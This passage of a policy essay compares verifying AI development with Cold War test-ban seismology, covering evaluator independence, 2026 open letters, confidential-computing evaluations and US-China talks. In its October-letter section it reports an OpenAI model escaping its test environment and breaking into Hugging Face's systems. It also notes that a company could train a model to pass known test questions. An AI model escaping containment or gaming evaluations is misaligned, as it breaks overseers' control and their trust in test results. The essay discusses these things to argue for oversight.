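The sharpest criticism of the forum's letter came from Bak-Coleman (2026), who doubts that its members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* argues that many of the forum's twelve organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many donors regard AI as a threat to human survival. It also traces how people have moved between the groups, their donors and the AI companies. The head of one non-profit, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran an AI programme at a philanthropic fund. A METR board member was a founding adviser to another evaluator.

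These links do not show that any finding is wrong. The field is small, and in 1959 the seismologists on the Berkner panel recommended a 25-fold increase in funding for their own field, which turned out to be money well spent. But the links could bias evaluators in different directions, because donors who fear catastrophe may prefer groups that find danger, while companies may prefer groups they expect to be cooperative.

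Admitting several evaluators reduces these biases only if the evaluators have different funders and professional ties. Ten evaluators with the same donors and former colleagues could agree and all be wrong, just as averaging more readings of Soviet tests did not remove test-site bias. Governments could help by funding some groups through bodies that do not care what the groups find, as the Coast and Geodetic Survey did not care in 1958 what its earthquake records meant for a test ban.

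### The statements of July and October 2026

The July statement by company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,171 signatures in one version and more than 1,300 by the time IFP assessed it. The signatories believe that their companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun people's ability to control it. Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

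The statement's signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was not a revolt by staff. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies, and that Guidelight was one of the two non-profits that organised it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind. The government had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another.

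Advice is most informative when it goes against the adviser's interest, and AI companies have mixed interests in a slowdown. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If all of them slow down together, today's leaders might keep their lead and face less danger. A leading company therefore gives up much less by supporting a joint slowdown than by pausing alone.

The statement contains little evidence. IFP divides the statement's argument into three claims: that automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that preparing to slow it is a good response. It finds empirical support for the first and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. In a simple METR forecast, more than 99 percent of research tasks are automated by 2032. IFP thinks that assessing such claims takes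 more than open letters and companies' private studies.

The signatures make support for coordination common knowledge, which John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as his reason for signing. An engineer who privately favours coordination may assume that colleagues and competitors do not, and a public list corrects this. However, the leading signatories all work for American companies or their subsidiaries, so Americans cannot learn from the list what Chinese engineers think, although Chinese engineers can learn something about American views.

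The October letter focused more narrowly on containing AI models. That summer, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures. They also wanted companies to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

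Hinton and Bengio have signed many warnings about AI, so their signatures add little information. The participation of security researchers is more informative. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed, told Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that the drafters had consulted people in both the AI and security communities.

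The register would also produce evidence, because companies would report every containment failure and the reports would eventually become public. Outsiders could then count failures, compare companies and test claims that safeguards are improving. The standard seismograph network similarly gave seismologists shared data in the 1960s. Companies might hide incidents or define them narrowly, so the register would work best with evaluators inside the companies who could compare it with internal records.

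Some people thought the new body was unnecessary. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, not to an existential threat. This is a good argument against treating them as signs of impending catastrophe, but a register would help to prevent engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the bloc's AI Act was sufficient, although it does not bind laboratories that keep a model out of Europe. The White House accord, which six American companies signed in September, is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" to cover testing, release and incident reports.

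### Proposals modelled on the Cold War

IFP's plan comes closest to a new Project Vela, the Pentagon programme that paid for modern seismology. CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to build prototypes of verification technology, with shared hardware for testing them and a data centre designed to let outsiders check everything it does. Philanthropists would finance prizes. DARPA, which ran Vela, and the National Science Foundation would set up research programmes.

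The Berkner panel proposed about $18 million a year for seismology in 1959, roughly $200 million at 2026 prices. That is more than twice what IFP recommends as a minimum for all of CAISI's work, although the consortium and the research programmes would have separate funding. How the government spends the money matters as much as the amount. Vela produced independent critics because it paid university scientists and made the data widely available. A consortium that industry helps to lead could easily produce good devices but no such critics. IFP's proposal to open the test hardware to non-profit groups as well as government and industry would help.

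Amodo, the engineering firm that is testing network taps, also cites Vela and the joint explosions of 1988 as models. It describes one arrangement in which the company that builds the equipment doesn't judge it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of AI chips in a research cluster. A government-funded "red team" that tries to defeat the devices has technical authority over the tests and publishes the results, including failures. Publishing the failures is particularly valuable because both firms would profit if governments bought verification equipment.

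Nobody has yet run a joint American and Chinese experiment on verifying AI. IFP suggests using the official dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures. An experiment could follow the pattern of 1987, when scientists in Kazakhstan set off 10-ton chemical charges because they could not record nuclear tests. Each side could train a small, public model on older chips while the other used its own instruments to estimate the size of the training run. Both would learn how large the errors in these estimates were without revealing a valuable model. Like the stations in Kazakhstan, such an experiment could not show what either government would do when it had something to hide.

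A standing expert group would need a more careful mandate. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification, but the existing network leaves out China. The seismologists' group in Geneva lasted twenty years because it included both superpowers and did not judge whether a treaty was verifiable. An AI group could specify and test methods of checking a declared training run and leave governments to decide how much error to accept. The body that the October signatories want would set standards for companies, which would make it closer to a regulator and probably harder for governments to agree on.

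Nuclear specialists have begun to offer help with AI verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) proposes an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. Panda and McKeon find that AI researchers often draw on two kinds of nuclear verification without distinguishing them: the IAEA's checks on civilian material within a state, and the checks that rival states make on each other. They think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, but still recommend doing the technical preparation before a political opening appears.

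The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, already runs a smaller exchange for mid-career national security staff. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes the first group's week with AI developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The programme teaches nuclear policy people about AI, while Panda and McKeon are more concerned with what AI specialists could learn about definitions, inspections and treaties.

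Nuclear experience is only a partial guide to verifying AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used differences in neutron emissions from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, see no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts in general would accept. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in the technical work because arms control specialists cannot supply such a measurement.

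### The OpenMined demonstration

One experiment showed how an evaluator and a company can work together without having to reveal their private data to each other. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with the British institute and Anthropic. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains that the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

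Like the company, the evaluator needs this protection. A test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A company that knew the questions in advance could also train its model to pass the test.

Experiments like this depend on hardware that can keep a computation secret. The best-known version, confidential computing, is available on recent Nvidia chips and works roughly as follows:

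1. Both sides read the test program and agree on it.
2. The company supplies its model and the evaluator supplies its questions, both encrypted.
3. The chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, and signs a record of which program it ran.
4. Only the agreed result comes out.

Harack thinks this approach could already work at scale for commercial models. It would let evaluators examine training data or a model's weights, whereas companies now generally let them only ask questions. It would also be useful without a treaty, such as for proving to customers which model is answering them.

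Harack would not rely on confidential computing between great powers, because engineers designed it to protect business data and a state with strong hackers might break it. The Chinese government would also have to trust an American company's chips and the keys that sign their records. For state secrets, he suggests recording hashes of the work as it happens and checking them later in a secure data centre that both sides oversee. He expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

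OpenMined's experiment also involved partners who wanted it to succeed, so it did not test whether a rival government would let foreigners in, as the NRDC's stations in Kazakhstan did. A few months after Harack wrote, the White House asked companies to withhold models from the British institute. Encryption could not have removed that obstacle, because it was an official's decision about who should see a model first.

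### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The agreements of autumn 2026 added a channel for incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", which could give technical experts somewhere to send their results. Their value will depend partly on whether the two governments include specialists in the dialogue or send only diplomats.

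Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a University of Pennsylvania project to find measures that both Washington and Beijing might accept. The project assumes that cooperation may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in either field alone, because concern about military AI has already produced modest progress there. It acknowledges that conditions for cooperation are poor. China is expanding its nuclear forces and tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, and the nuclear powers are investing in deterrence.

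Scientists from the two countries have been talking unofficially for longer. In 2023 leading Chinese and Western researchers warned that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They called for international coordination and recommended that governments require registration of models above a certain capability level, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and the 2024 Venice statement called for independent research on verification.

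These scientists agreed on the danger from the start, whereas Americans at Pugwash took several years to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous. They have made less progress on technical detail. The nearest precedent for a next step is the 1962 proposal for sealed seismic stations by six physicists and seismologists. A few American and Chinese engineers could similarly draw up one check on one kind of declared computation and take it to their governments. Outsiders find it as hard to judge the Chinese participants' influence in Beijing as they once did Artsimovich's in Moscow.

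### Objections to the technical work

Many Americans would object that joint research helps China. If verification made a slowdown possible, the country that was behind could use the time to catch up. Engineers who work together on detecting evasion also learn how to evade. The Soviet seismologists who joined the NRDC project did learn more about modern equipment. In return, Americans got recordings from Kazakhstan that they could not have made at home.

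Much of the work carries little of this risk. The United States can build test hardware, pay red teams and support university groups without inviting anyone from China, and learning how to verify a slowdown would not commit it to one. Joint experiments could wait until both sides had methods worth comparing. IFP's plan also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give Washington more time and leverage. The controls may provide that leverage, but a Chinese official could see the plan as a scheme to keep China behind and then inspect it. That would make joint work harder to arrange, much as American plans to place instruments on Soviet soil aroused suspicion in Moscow.

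The other serious objection is that research becomes an excuse for delay. In the 1980s some American officials used arguments about measuring yields to postpone a test ban. Companies that dislike regulation could support verification research for years and oppose every rule until that research was finished. The October signatories tried to avoid this by asking companies to adopt strict containment immediately while governments worked on formal oversight. Governments could also start with checks that need no new technology, such as counting chips in declared data centres and interviewing staff.

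IFP offers a partial safeguard. It proposes that governments specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and at what threshold they would act. If governments also stated how accurate a check had to be, engineers would know when they had succeeded, and officials would find it harder to raise the standard afterwards. The Ford administration accepted a factor-of-two error in estimates of Soviet tests, but nothing bound the Reagan administration to the same standard.
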